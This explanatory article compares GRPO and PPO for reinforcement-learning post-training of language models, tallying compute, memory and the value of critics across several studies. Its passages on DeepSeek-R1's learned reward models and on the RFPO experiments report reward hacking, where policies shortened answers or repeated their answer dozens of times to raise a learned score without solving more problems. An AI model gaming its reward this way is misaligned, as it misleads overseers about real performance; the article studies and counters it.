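People often say that GRPO halves the cost of PPO. Besta and colleagues show that the difference in compute between the two methods is exactly the value network's forward and backward passes, and that the difference in model memory is exactly its model state. For the 8-billion-parameter example, with a value network as large as the policy, this gives:

| Other networks in the run | PPO arithmetic | GRPO arithmetic | Saving | PPO model state | GRPO model state | Saving |
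|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and reference model | 22PT | 14PT | 36% | 288 GB | 160 GB | 44% |
| Reference model only | 20PT | 12PT | 40% | 272 GB | 144 GB | 47% |
| None | 18PT | 10PT | 44% | 256 GB | 128 GB | 50% |

The claim is nearly right for memory and somewhat overstated for arithmetic. Between PPO in the first row and GRPO in the last, part of the 55% saving in arithmetic and 56% saving in memory comes from dropping the reward model and the reference model, which a PPO run could also do. The saving also depends on the size of the value network. For the largest InstructGPT, whose value network was far smaller than the policy, GRPO would have saved only about 2% of the arithmetic.

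The claim is wrong for elapsed time when generation takes most of the step. In the synchronous step that Iso and colleagues timed for an 8-billion-parameter policy, generation took 134 of 185 seconds, computing log-probabilities took 18 and the update took 31. A value network of the same size needs one forward pass and one update, so it would add about 49 seconds if it ran at the same speed and nothing overlapped. A PPO step would then take about 235 seconds, of which GRPO would save 21%. If generation takes 83% of a PPO step, as it can on reasoning tasks, removing the value network must save less than 17%. If the value network runs on separate GPUs in parallel with the policy, removing it saves even less time, but the saving in GPU-hours does not shrink.

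The memory freed by removing the value network can also shorten generation by letting each GPU work on more responses at once. How much this helps depends on whether the value network would otherwise be in GPU memory during generation. DeepSeek's training system moves each model out of GPU memory when that model's phase of the step ends.

### One advantage for the whole rollout

GRPO gives the same advantage to every token in a rollout. If a policy makes a mistake but corrects it and reaches the right answer, training makes the mistake more likely along with the correction. An accurate value network's prediction would fall after the mistake and rise after the correction, so PPO with λ below 1 could give the two passages different advantages. GRPO computes advantages as PPO does with λ = 1, except that it uses the group's mean reward in place of every value prediction and divides the result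 by the group's standard deviation.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) argues that dropping the value network loses little in long reasoning, because a value network can't predict the final reward well from an unfinished rollout. The policy may later revise or contradict what it wrote. In DeepSeek's test on MATH, PPO nearly matched GRPO once λ was set to 1. The next section covers more detailed experiments on this question.

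### Groups that teach nothing

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero because each reward equals the group mean. The G rollouts the policy generated then contribute nothing to its update, except through any penalty for diverging from the reference model. *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that any baseline computed from the group alone has this problem.

Suppose the policy solves a prompt with probability p and its rollouts are independent. All G rollouts succeed with probability p^G, and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Both can't happen, so the chance of an uninformative group is

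p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 | Groups generated per informative group, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | about 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 4% | 1.8 |
| 0.98 | 85% | 72% | 27% | 3.6 |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% | 6.7 |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the policy solves 2% of the time produces uninformative groups as often as one that it solves 98% of the time. The last column is 1 divided by the chance that a group is informative.

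Larger groups are more often informative, but they don't reduce the number of rollouts needed to get an informative group. At p = 0.98, the policy needs on average 54 rollouts to get one informative group of 8, 58 for a group of 16 and 88 for a group of 64. It needs this many because failures are rare on such a prompt.

If the training software discards uninformative groups and generates replacements, generation compute is multiplied by the last column of the table. For prompts at p = 0.98, generation rises from 2PT to 7.2PT, and the total for a step rises from 10PT to 15.2PT. Step time can increase by a larger factor than compute. If generation time grows in proportion to the number of rollouts, the 185-second step would take about 535 seconds.

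These replacements can cancel out what GRPO saves by dropping the value network. They need as much arithmetic as an equal-sized value network (8PT) when 80% of groups are uninformative. Based on the same 185-second step, they take as much time as the value network (49 seconds) when only 27% of groups are uninformative. PPO wouldn't avoid the waste entirely, because an accurate value network predicts 0.98 on these prompts, so a success has an advantage of only 0.02 and the model learns very little from it.

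In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model attempt each of 37,970 mathematics problems eight times. The model got all eight attempts right or all eight wrong on 51.4% of the problems. Choosing prompts at random from this pool therefore wastes about half the generation at the start of training.

For agents, a wasted group also uses outside resources. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (Duncun, Ellison and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which each rollout could make up to five searches and read up to five pages before the software could determine whether its group would be informative. The paper also points out that rollouts may not be independent if they all read the same page, in which case the formula no longer holds.

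### Dynamic sampling in DAPO

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) of ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results with an open 32-billion-parameter model. The model scored 30% on AIME 2024, a US school mathematics competition, after training with plain GRPO, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained it. They found that the number of prompts with perfect scores kept rising during training, so fewer and fewer groups in each batch affected the policy.

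Their remedy, dynamic sampling, generates groups for more prompts than the batch needs and keeps only groups with at least one success and one failure. If the batch isn't full, the policy generates groups for new prompts until it is. Each batch had 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each. Yu and colleagues first made four other changes, to the clipping limits, token weighting and the treatment of overlong responses, which raised the score from 30% to 42%. Adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. They also dropped the penalty for drift, which removes the reference model and its 2PT of compute.

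Yu and colleagues report that dynamic sampling had little effect on total training time. Training took fewer steps, and in a synchronous system the longest responses largely determine how long generation takes, so extra prompts can use GPUs that would otherwise be idle. The argument about idle GPUs is weaker for an asynchronous system, which already keeps them busy, and when the extra prompts come in successive rounds, because each round has its own longest response.

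Reported step counts don't include the extra generation. The DAPO run passed DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps, but those steps are policy updates, not rounds of generation. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), such runs normally take several times as many sampling steps as learning steps, for example five times as many.

The extra cost in other experiments ranges widely:

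- Duncun and colleagues' figures imply that dynamic sampling used about 1.6 times as many rollouts as plain GRPO on mathematics and 1.7 times as many tool calls on web questions. On a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy in mathematics rose from 45.2% to 46.2%.
- *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains an agent to write database queries, generates rollouts for 12 candidate prompts for every place in the batch. It scores them before computing log-probabilities, so it runs the later stages only on the groups it keeps. Even so, generation requires 24PT instead of 2PT, which brings a step to 32PT, well above the 22PT of PPO with four equal networks.
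- Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Dynamic sampling didn't improve performance, and the best results overall came from DAPO with dynamic sampling switched off.

The benefit of dynamic sampling probably depends on how many prompts the policy has mastered or can't yet solve, which may be why it was large in Yu and colleagues' long run and absent in Lian's. Dynamic sampling also changes what the policy learns from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO for discarding most of the hardest and easiest prompts, which biases training towards problems of medium difficulty. Its method gives harder prompts more rollouts, so the policy is more likely to succeed at least once.

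Other methods try to avoid generating the uninformative groups. Koyluoglu sorts prompts into nine bins by the untrained model's score out of eight, keeps a running estimate of how much rewards vary in each bin, and mostly chooses prompts from the bins where they vary most. This removed 55% to 96% of the uninformative groups, and DAPO needed 2.1 times as many rollouts to reach the same accuracy. But the initial sorting required about 304,000 rollouts, more than nine times as many as the largest training run in the experiment. Such a method saves compute only if many runs share the sorted prompts, as Koyluoglu's runs with this method did, or if the training run is much longer. Duncun and colleagues estimate each prompt's success rate during training, after a warm-up on only part of the pool. Their method used 30% fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling and reached 48.6%.

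### DeepSeek-R1's rewards

DeepSeek-AI first trained R1-Zero from the base model DeepSeek-V3, without supervised fine-tuning. Each step used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions. The maximum rollout length was 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, a value network of the same size would have needed 10.7 terabytes of model state, which would fill the memory of about 134 of the 512 GPUs in the run.

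R1-Zero also had no reward model. Programs computed its rewards by adding an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight. For accuracy, a program compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer, or ran code against test cases. The format reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. DeepSeek-AI left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was difficult to determine. The checks needed no GPU memory but could be slow, so the system ran them while other rollouts were still in progress.

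DeepSeek-AI says it avoided neural reward models in reasoning training, whether for scoring final answers or individual steps, because they were susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them would also have required substantial compute and complicated the training system. DeepSeek-AI did not cite the compute needed for the reward model's forward pass, which would have added 2PT, or about 17%, to the 12PT of GRPO with a reference model.

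R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek-AI started with supervised fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples and then ran reinforcement learning with the same kind of rewards, plus one for staying in one language. After another round of supervised fine-tuning came a second stage of reinforcement learning, which also covered writing, general questions and safety. No program can check whether an essay is helpful, so in this stage DeepSeek-AI brought back two reward models:

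- The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, and its instructions were to write its own answer before judging. The pairs that DeepSeek-AI kept therefore required at least 264,000 written judgements. The trained reward model reads only the final answer.
- The safety model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, each with a label of safe or unsafe. It reads the reasoning as well as the answer.

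The helpfulness model has the same architecture as R1, with an added output for the score. Each general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness or the safety data, so only one reward model has to process each rollout.

The second stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek-AI used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. In one experiment with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. If both reward models were as large as the policy and scored every rollout in those 400 steps, they would have added about 4% to the arithmetic of the whole stage, so reward hacking limited their use, rather than compute. This matters for oversight because safety was one of the aims that depended on a learned reward model in this run.

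### The published cost of the run

DeepSeek-AI reports using 147,000 Nvidia H800 GPU-hours for R1. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 of these, creating the data for supervised fine-tuning took 5,000, and training R1 took 41,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost is $294,000.

The total leaves out the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 and earlier experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model. It also has no entry for training the reward models or for the people who rewrote and checked reasoning examples.

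R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, or 5.3 million rollouts in total. Each rollout cost about 4 cents, including the updates. Checking an answer with a program adds almost nothing to that cost, whereas a judge costing 4 cents per rollout would have doubled the cost of the run.

### Other ways to form a baseline

Several other methods work without a value network. Besta and colleagues list RLOO and ReMax, which use different baselines. REINFORCE++, by Hu and colleagues, normalises rewards over a batch that includes many prompts, as Lian notes. Dr. GRPO is a correction to GRPO. The table gives the advantages these methods compute for the earlier group with two successes in eight.

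| Method | Baseline | Success | Failure | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Mean of the group, then division by the group's standard deviation | 1.73 | −0.58 | None beyond the group |
| Dr. GRPO | Mean of the group, with no division | 0.75 | −0.25 | None beyond the group |
| RLOO | Mean of the other rollouts in the group | 0.86 | −0.29 | None beyond the group |
| ReMax | Reward of one extra rollout that always takes the most likely token | 0 or 1 | −1 or 0 | One rollout per prompt |
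| REINFORCE++ | Mean of the batch, then division by the batch's standard deviation | 1 (if half the batch succeeds) | −1 (if half the batch succeeds) | None |

ReMax can use a single training rollout per prompt, but the baseline rollout then doubles generation from 2PT to 4PT. Its values in the table depend on whether the baseline rollout succeeds. REINFORCE++ also works with one rollout per prompt, and it still updates the policy when all the rewards in a group are equal. But its baseline doesn't account for prompt difficulty, so the advantage is almost always positive for easy prompts and negative for hard ones.

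The original GRPO loss has a bias that can increase the compute needed for training. It divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets. This favours long wrong answers, which take longer to generate and require more arithmetic in every pass. Dr. GRPO removes the bias, as Verma (2026) explains in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*.

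### Use in later open models

DeepSeek also used GRPO for its general models DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Among later work, *AgentMath* (2025), a model that solves mathematics problems with tools, uses GRPO without the penalty for drift, and ReToolSQL uses a group-based method with dynamic sampling. Besta and colleagues write that recent reasoning systems often use methods like GRPO, largely because removing the value network reduces memory and simplifies large-scale generation. PPO is still used, and they name VAPO as a reasoning system that kept the value network and improved how it was trained.

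Some of the largest open models of 2026 go through reinforcement learning several times. Lambert describes a recipe behind MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, in which developers train a separate specialist for each domain and then train a single model to imitate them all. Developers who used value networks in this recipe would have to train one for each specialist.

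## Two experiments of 2026 on whether a value network repays its cost

GRPO uses less compute per rollout than PPO because it drops the value network. But a good value network can reduce the number of rollouts a run needs, so GRPO doesn't necessarily use less compute overall. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 measured parts of this tradeoff. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs at Scale AI. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed the value network's part of a training step, then tried to make the network more useful by using its predictions as the reward. Both papers call the value network the critic, as most of the literature does.

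### Why critics failed on long reasoning

The case against critics rested on direct tests of their accuracy as well as on their memory use. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on MATH and tested its critic's predictions. They measured the true value of a partial solution by having the policy complete it 256 times and counting the correct answers. At best, about 65% of the critic's predictions came within 0.05 of the true value. For most of training, the critic identified the best of five next steps sampled from the same point about as often as random guessing would.

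The critics in these experiments looked well trained by the usual measure, explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than a constant. They scored between 0.7 and 0.9. But a critic can score well just by recognising which problems are hard. Li and colleagues later scored partial solutions with their own critic and found that, over the first 2,000 tokens, more than 95% of the variation in its scores came from differences between problems. GRPO's group mean already accounts for a problem's difficulty, so a critic that has learned only to recognise difficulty adds little.

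*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports a more drastic failure. When the researchers used standard PPO to train a 32-billion-parameter model to reason at length, its responses soon became much shorter, and it scored 5.6% on AIME. They found two causes, both in the critic.

Starting the critic as a copy of a reward model, as in InstructGPT, can cause the policy to drift towards short responses. Reward models tend to give low scores to unfinished text. If PPO uses these scores as predictions, they rise steadily along a response, and PPO wrongly credits each rise to the latest token. Each token is also credited with the false gains that come after it, so the earliest tokens get the most false credit.

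The other cause was the usual setting of λ = 0.95, which gives the final reward a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, at a token 100 places before the end. In a response of several thousand tokens, the critic's training targets therefore consist almost entirely of its own earlier predictions.

### Repairing the critic

Yuan and colleagues fixed the first problem by training the critic on rollouts from a frozen policy before reinforcement learning began. For the second, they set λ to 1 for the critic's targets and kept a lower value for the policy's advantages. With an 8,000-token context, AIME accuracy rose to about 42%, compared with 36% for GRPO. When they set λ to 1 for the policy as well, accuracy was 29%, so the policy benefited somewhat from relying on the critic.

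Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, also adjusted λ to the length of each response:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

where l is the number of tokens and α sets how far the method relies on observed rewards instead of the critic's predictions. They used α = 0.05, which gives λ = 0.9 for a response of 200 tokens and 0.995 for one of 4,000. *VAPO* made seven changes to PPO in all. Removing the three that concern the critic did the following to the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter model:

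| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| PPO without the changes | 5 |
| GRPO (DeepSeek's run) | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO without pretraining the critic | 11 |
| VAPO with the same λ for critic and policy | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| VAPO | 60 |

The other four changes were worth between 5 and 14 points each, so the critic doesn't explain the whole lead over DAPO.

VAPO matched DAPO's score in 60% as many update steps, but whether it used less compute depends partly on how many rollouts DAPO discarded. A critic as large as the policy raises the arithmetic per step from 10PT to 18PT, so if DAPO kept every rollout, VAPO would need about 8% more arithmetic over the whole run. If DAPO generated five rollouts for every one it kept, each of its steps would also take 18PT, and VAPO would use 40% less. The published step counts aren't enough to determine which method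 used less compute.

Shrinking the critic is another option. Wei and colleagues cite recent methods that use "mini-critics" or a critic that shares the policy's backbone. A critic with a tenth of the policy's parameters would add 0.8PT to a step. In the 8-billion-parameter example, it would need 12.8 GB of model state instead of 128 GB. OpenAI had already used a much smaller critic with its largest InstructGPT policy, but neither of the 2026 experiments varied the critic's size.

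Developers can also make the critic's task easier by giving it information that the policy doesn't have. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) gave the critic the solved grid while the policy worked on a Sudoku puzzle. Without the solution, the critic has to solve much of the puzzle itself to know whether a move was good. The extra information doesn't bias the training as long as λ is 1 and the information doesn't depend on the token under evaluation. The second condition allows a fixed reference answer but rules out the outcome of the same rollout.

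In tests with 4-billion-parameter models, critics with extra information led to higher rewards than ordinary critics on all the tasks, with the largest gain on Sudoku. The tests also included a mix of the group mean and the critic's prediction, which started with the group mean alone and shifted weight to the critic as its predictions improved. The mix did better than an ordinary critic on all four tasks and better than the group mean on two. On Sudoku, the group mean did better than the mix.

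Venkatraman and colleagues found that, on responses of up to 8,192 tokens, λ = 0.999888 gave clearly higher rewards than λ = 1. DeepSeek's comparison for R1 used only 0.95 and 1, so it couldn't have shown the effect of such a small change. But Venkatraman and colleagues matched the methods by number of rollouts, not by compute. Their results therefore show that a critic can improve learning per rollout, but not that the improvement justifies the critic's extra compute.

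### PPO against GRPO at many batch sizes

Wei and colleagues suspected that earlier papers disagreed about critics because each had tested a single batch size. They varied the batch size (here, the number of rollouts per policy update), the reliance on the critic, and the type of task. Within each setting, PPO and GRPO started from the same policy and used the same training objective, so they differed mainly in how they computed advantages.

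There were three kinds of task. The first kind used two standard robotics simulations, Pendulum and HalfCheetah, in which a tiny network controls a swinging pole or a running figure for 5, 25 or 200 actions. These simulations take so little compute that the true gradient can be estimated very accurately. The other two kinds used language models, in 96 runs. A 3-billion-parameter model solved mathematics problems in a single response, and a 4-billion-parameter model worked as a terminal agent, running commands in a sandbox for up to 64 turns before hidden tests checked the result.

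They used VAPO's formula for λ to set how much training relies on the critic. At the first token of a long response, the observed reward gets a weight of about e^(−1/α), and the critic's later predictions get the rest. The reward's weight is 0.00005 for α = 0.1, 0.14 for α = 0.5, and 0.51 for α = 1.5. VAPO itself used α = 0.05, which puts even more weight on the critic.

### Why batch size can decide the winner

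The gradient from a batch of rollouts estimates the direction in which the policy should move. The estimate can be wrong because the batch happened to contain unusual rollouts, but this noise shrinks as the batch grows. Errors in the critic's predictions can also bias the estimate, and more rollouts don't correct that. Wei and colleagues look only at the gradient's direction, since common optimisers such as Adam largely ignore its length.

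For each method, c is the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true gradient, so a c of 1 means no bias in direction. The noise scale ν is the variance of the gradient per rollout, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of B rollouts,

expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

The formula follows from splitting the batch gradient into its average and noise. The noise averages out to zero along the true direction, so the numerator is c times the length of the average gradient. But noise in all the other directions makes the batch gradient longer, by a factor of about √(1 + ν/B), which reduces the cosine. The cosine depends mostly on the noise when batches are small and approaches its maximum, c, when they are very large.

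A critic usually lowers both c and ν. If GRPO has the values c₁ and ν₁, and PPO the lower values c₂ and ν₂, the two methods are equally accurate at

B* = (c₂²ν₁ − c₁²ν₂) / (c₁² − c₂²)

If GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000, and PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 1,000, then B* is (2,560 − 1,000) / 0.36, or about 4,333 rollouts.

| Rollouts per update | GRPO's expected cosine | PPO's expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
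| 256 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 4,333 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 65,536 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

If PPO relies less on the critic, c₂ moves closer to c₁ and the curves cross at larger batches. If c₁ and c₂ are equal and PPO has less noise, the curves approach each other but never cross.

A critic should also help more on longer tasks. A rollout has one reward between 0 and 1 however many actions it contains, and each action adds randomness to the gradient. Wei and colleagues prove that the gradient's variance is at most proportional to the number of actions, so a task ten times as long may need a batch up to ten times as large to estimate the gradient as accurately.

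Their measurements in the control tasks mostly support this account. They estimated c and ν from batches of 65,536 rollouts and used the formula to predict the cosine at six smaller batch sizes. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. As the task grew from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum. But the critic didn't always reduce noise, as PPO had the lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons in HalfCheetah.

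The training results followed the same pattern. In Pendulum, GRPO overtook the PPO variant that relied most on its critic at 4 rollouts per update when the task had 5 actions, at 256 when it had 25, and at 65,536 when it had 200. Across all tasks, GRPO finished ahead of that variant in six of seven comparisons, but Wei and colleagues count only six wins in 16 comparisons with the variants that relied less on the critic. The formula applies less directly to the language-model runs, because they used Adam and some rollouts from older policies.

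In mathematics, the best PPO variant beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 rollouts per update. With 1,024 rollouts, GRPO reached 48.3%, PPO with α = 0.1 reached 46.3%, and the other two PPO variants reached about 48%. No run with larger batches did better on average, so a developer who can run 1,024 rollouts per update has little reason to train a critic for these short problems.

### The terminal agents

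The test on agents is the more important one, since each rollout can take tens of thousands of tokens and dozens of commands. The table gives average scores on the benchmarks Terminal-Bench 2.1 and TB-Lite after 200 updates. The untrained model scored 18.0%.

| Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
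| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 rollouts per update did about as well as GRPO with 512. Wei and colleagues estimate that the PPO run took 91 GPU-hours and the GRPO run 342. At 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched the scores of the two PPO variants and used 18% to 29% less compute.

They conclude that critics are worth using only at small compute budgets. This seems too pessimistic for the two benchmarks, where PPO with α = 1.5 at 512 rollouts matched GRPO at 2,048. But on held-out tasks from the same collection as the training tasks, GRPO at 2,048 was well ahead, with 70.8% against 62.3%. Which comparison matters more depends on whether the developer wants the model to do well on new kinds of tasks or on tasks like those in training.

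The 91 GPU-hours exclude about 50 used to pretrain the critic, which all the PPO runs shared, on 16,000 rollouts. Adding all 50 to a single run would bring its total to about 141 GPU-hours, still 41% of GRPO's 342. The estimate also excludes the sandboxes' CPU time. Every run averaged between 26 and 30 turns per rollout, so CPU time should grow roughly in proportion to the number of rollouts. Counting it would therefore increase PPO's advantage at small batches and reduce GRPO's percentage saving at 2,048 rollouts.

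Each terminal-agent result comes from one training run, and the published error bars reflect only repeated tests of the same trained model. Another run could give a different ranking, especially where the gap is a point or two.

The critics also had privileged inputs, which for terminal agents were the grading tests and the target state of the machine. In mathematics, Wei and colleagues also trained a critic without such inputs. It explained 53% of the variance in rewards at the last token, compared with 97% for the privileged critic, but the resulting policies differed by at most 0.9 points on validation problems. This suggests that the privileged inputs mattered less in mathematics than in Sudoku. No such comparison exists for the terminal agents, where a critic without the tests might do much worse.

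The terminal-agent comparison is also limited because every run had 200 updates, regardless of batch size. With the compute used for the 512-rollout GRPO run, GRPO with 128 rollouts could have made about four times as many updates and might have caught up with PPO. The experiment shows that a critic can replace a larger batch, but not that adding a critic works better than using the same compute for more updates.

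PPO also had more varied batches. Its 128 rollouts each came from a different task, while GRPO's covered only 8 tasks, with 16 rollouts per task. In mathematics and HalfCheetah, changing GRPO's group size would hardly have improved its gradients, but Wei and colleagues didn't check this for terminal agents. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that GRPO, unlike methods that use single rollouts, has to wait for the slowest rollout in each group, which makes the other rollouts staler in asynchronous training.

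### A critic that also supplies the reward

Li and colleagues observed that developers usually discard the critic after training, although it has learned to predict whether an answer will be correct. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with PPO for 800 steps, using a program to check the answers in 563,200 rollouts. Then they froze the critic and continued training the policy, with the critic's score at the last token as the only reward. They call this method Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO) because the second stage needs no external rewards.

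If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the critic's prediction at the last token estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Given a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same problem, the frozen critic scored the correct one higher about 84% of the time. PPO already runs the critic over every rollout to get its baselines, so using this estimate as the reward needs no extra pass.

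Li and colleagues timed the steps on eight A100 GPUs, with 1,024 rollouts of up to 5,120 tokens.

| Part of the step | Arithmetic | PPO | RFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 2PT | 181 s | 176 s |
| Policy log-probabilities | 2PT | 43 s | 42 s |
| Critic predictions | 2PT | 38 s | 37 s |
| Policy update | 6PT | 160 s | 156 s |
| Critic update | 6PT | 151 s | none |
| Advantages and copying of weights | | 6 s | 6 s |
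| Whole step | 18PT for PPO, 12PT for RFPO | 582 s | 421 s |

The PPO critic accounts for 8PT of the 18PT of arithmetic (44%), but 189 of the 582 seconds (32%). The shares differ because generation takes 31% of the time for 11% of the arithmetic. Outside generation, the critic accounts for half the arithmetic and 47% of the time. As a rule of thumb, a critic as large as the policy takes about half of the time not spent on generation. If generation takes 80% of a PPO step, the critic should take about 10%, provided that no stages overlap.

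Freezing the critic also lowered peak memory from 32.4 to 23.0 GB per GPU. Of the 9.4 GB saved, 7.0 GB was model state, and most of the rest was activations stored for the critic's backward pass.

Over 300 steps, RFPO took 281 GPU-hours and PPO took 388, a saving of 107 GPU-hours per run. But the first stage of training, which produced the critic, took 901 GPU-hours, so a developer who trained the critic only for this purpose would need nine runs to recover that time. The first stage also produced the policy from which both methods started. A developer who wanted that policy anyway would get the critic as a by-product and save GPU-hours from the first run.

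The comparison with PPO also makes RFPO look better than a comparison with GRPO would. GRPO with a programmatic verifier would need neither the critic's update nor its predictions, so its step would take about 393 seconds, less than RFPO's 421. Li and colleagues didn't run that comparison. Where a verifier takes little compute, RFPO's advantage has to come from something other than compute per step, such as not needing reference answers.

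In a separate evaluation on four benchmarks, the average score rose from 40.0% to 41.1% with RFPO and to 41.8% with PPO. Li and colleagues describe the methods as on a par, but neither improved the model much in these 300 steps, so the test could show only a small difference between them.

Li and colleagues offer another explanation for the poor reputation of critics, which is that making several updates on each batch destabilizes training. Among 74 of their runs, 23 of the 29 with several updates per batch became unstable, compared with 8 of the 45 with a single update. But the runs differed in other ways too, and the final recipe sets λ to 1 and trains the critic alone for the first 30 steps, which avoids both problems that Yuan and colleagues had found. Stable training with one update per batch therefore doesn't show that the earlier repairs were unnecessary.

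### Shorter answers and higher scores

In the first attempt to use the critic's raw score as the reward, the policy shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps, and its validation accuracy fell by 17 points. By step 230, accuracy was down 32 points. Meanwhile, the average score rose until it was 0.70 above the true share of correct answers. This run used an earlier policy and critic. When the final pair was trained on the raw score, responses still shortened by 35% within 87 steps.

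This is reward hacking, and it came from the critic's bias against long answers. Long answers in the data were more often wrong, so the critic was partly right to score them lower. But among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, it still scored longer ones lower. Wrong answers, for example, had an average score of 0.37 when short and 0.17 when long. The policy could therefore raise its reward by writing less, without solving more problems.

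Li and colleagues corrected the score in two steps, using 512 rollouts whose answers a program had checked. First they sorted the rollouts into ten groups by length. In each group they measured how far the scores of correct answers deviated from the average for all correct answers, did the same for wrong answers, and averaged the two deviations. Subtracting the result from the score removes much of the effect of length while preserving the gap between correct and wrong answers.

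Then they replaced the corrected score with a reward of 1 if the score was above 0.5215 and 0 otherwise. They chose this threshold so that 53.5% of rollouts received a reward of 1, matching the share of correct answers. The new reward agreed with the program on 93.4% of the 512 rollouts. Raising the score of an already accepted answer does not increase this reward, so any remaining bias is much harder to exploit.

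Both steps were necessary. With a threshold but no length correction, responses became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points. With the fullest length correction tested but no threshold, responses became 34% longer. Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 21.2% to 29.2%, above PPO's highest accuracy, and then fell to 16.2%. By then the policy was stating its answer an average of 68 times per response, up from about two. With both steps, response length stayed within 13% of its starting value in three runs of 310 to 378 steps.

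The threshold didn't stop all drift. At the start, the share of rollouts with a reward of 1 was at most one percentage point above the true share of correct answers, but by step 300 the gap had grown to about 5 points. When a program checked a random half of the rollouts, the gap ended at 1.3 points. Developers who can't check every rollout may therefore be able to keep a learned reward close to actual correctness by checking only some of them.

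A critic can also score a rollout before it ends, which helps when long rollouts delay a training step. Li and colleagues tested this by stopping rollouts at 4,096 tokens, which left about half unfinished. RFPO then averaged 47.6% on two mathematics benchmarks using 264 GPU-hours, compared with 46.6% using 327 GPU-hours for PPO under the same limit. PPO with the 5,120-token limit averaged 48.3% using 388 GPU-hours. Stopping at 1,024 tokens was too early, as only 0.7% of rollouts finished and most of the rollouts the critic would have accepted were wrong. In a run with that limit and the raw score, validation accuracy fell from 49% to 39%.

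### How many rollouts a critic has to save

If a critic uses a fraction s of PPO's compute per rollout, GRPO uses 1 − s times as much compute per rollout as PPO. PPO uses less compute overall if the critic reduces the number of rollouts needed by more than a fraction s. The table gives this break-even point for several cases, excluding pretraining compute.

| Case | Rollouts the critic has to save |
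|---|---|
| Arithmetic alone, critic as large as the policy | 44% |
| 4-billion-parameter policy, step timed by Li and colleagues | 32% |
| 8-billion-parameter policy, step timed by Iso and colleagues, with an estimated critic | 21% |
| Terminal agents at 2,048 rollouts per update, from Wei and colleagues | 18–29% |

In the terminal-agent experiment, the critic let a batch of 128 rollouts replace one of 512, a 75% saving that was far more than needed to offset the critic's own compute. At 2,048 rollouts per update, PPO and GRPO scored the same with equal batches, so in that comparison the critic saved no rollouts and all the compute spent on it was wasted.

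A critic has to save fewer rollouts to break even when each rollout also incurs costs outside the training cluster. If the sandboxes and tool calls for a rollout cost as much as its GPU time, the critic's share of the total halves, and for the terminal agents it would have to save only 9% to 15% of rollouts. A critic is therefore most likely to repay its cost on long tasks with expensive environments, especially if several runs can share its pretraining, and least likely to on short mathematics problems with a cheap verifier and large batches.

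A critic also has to fit in memory, and one as large as the policy doubles the model state. The largest language model in either experiment had 4 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the savings in rollouts carry over to much larger policies, where this memory matters most.

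## Software agents: running tests as the reward

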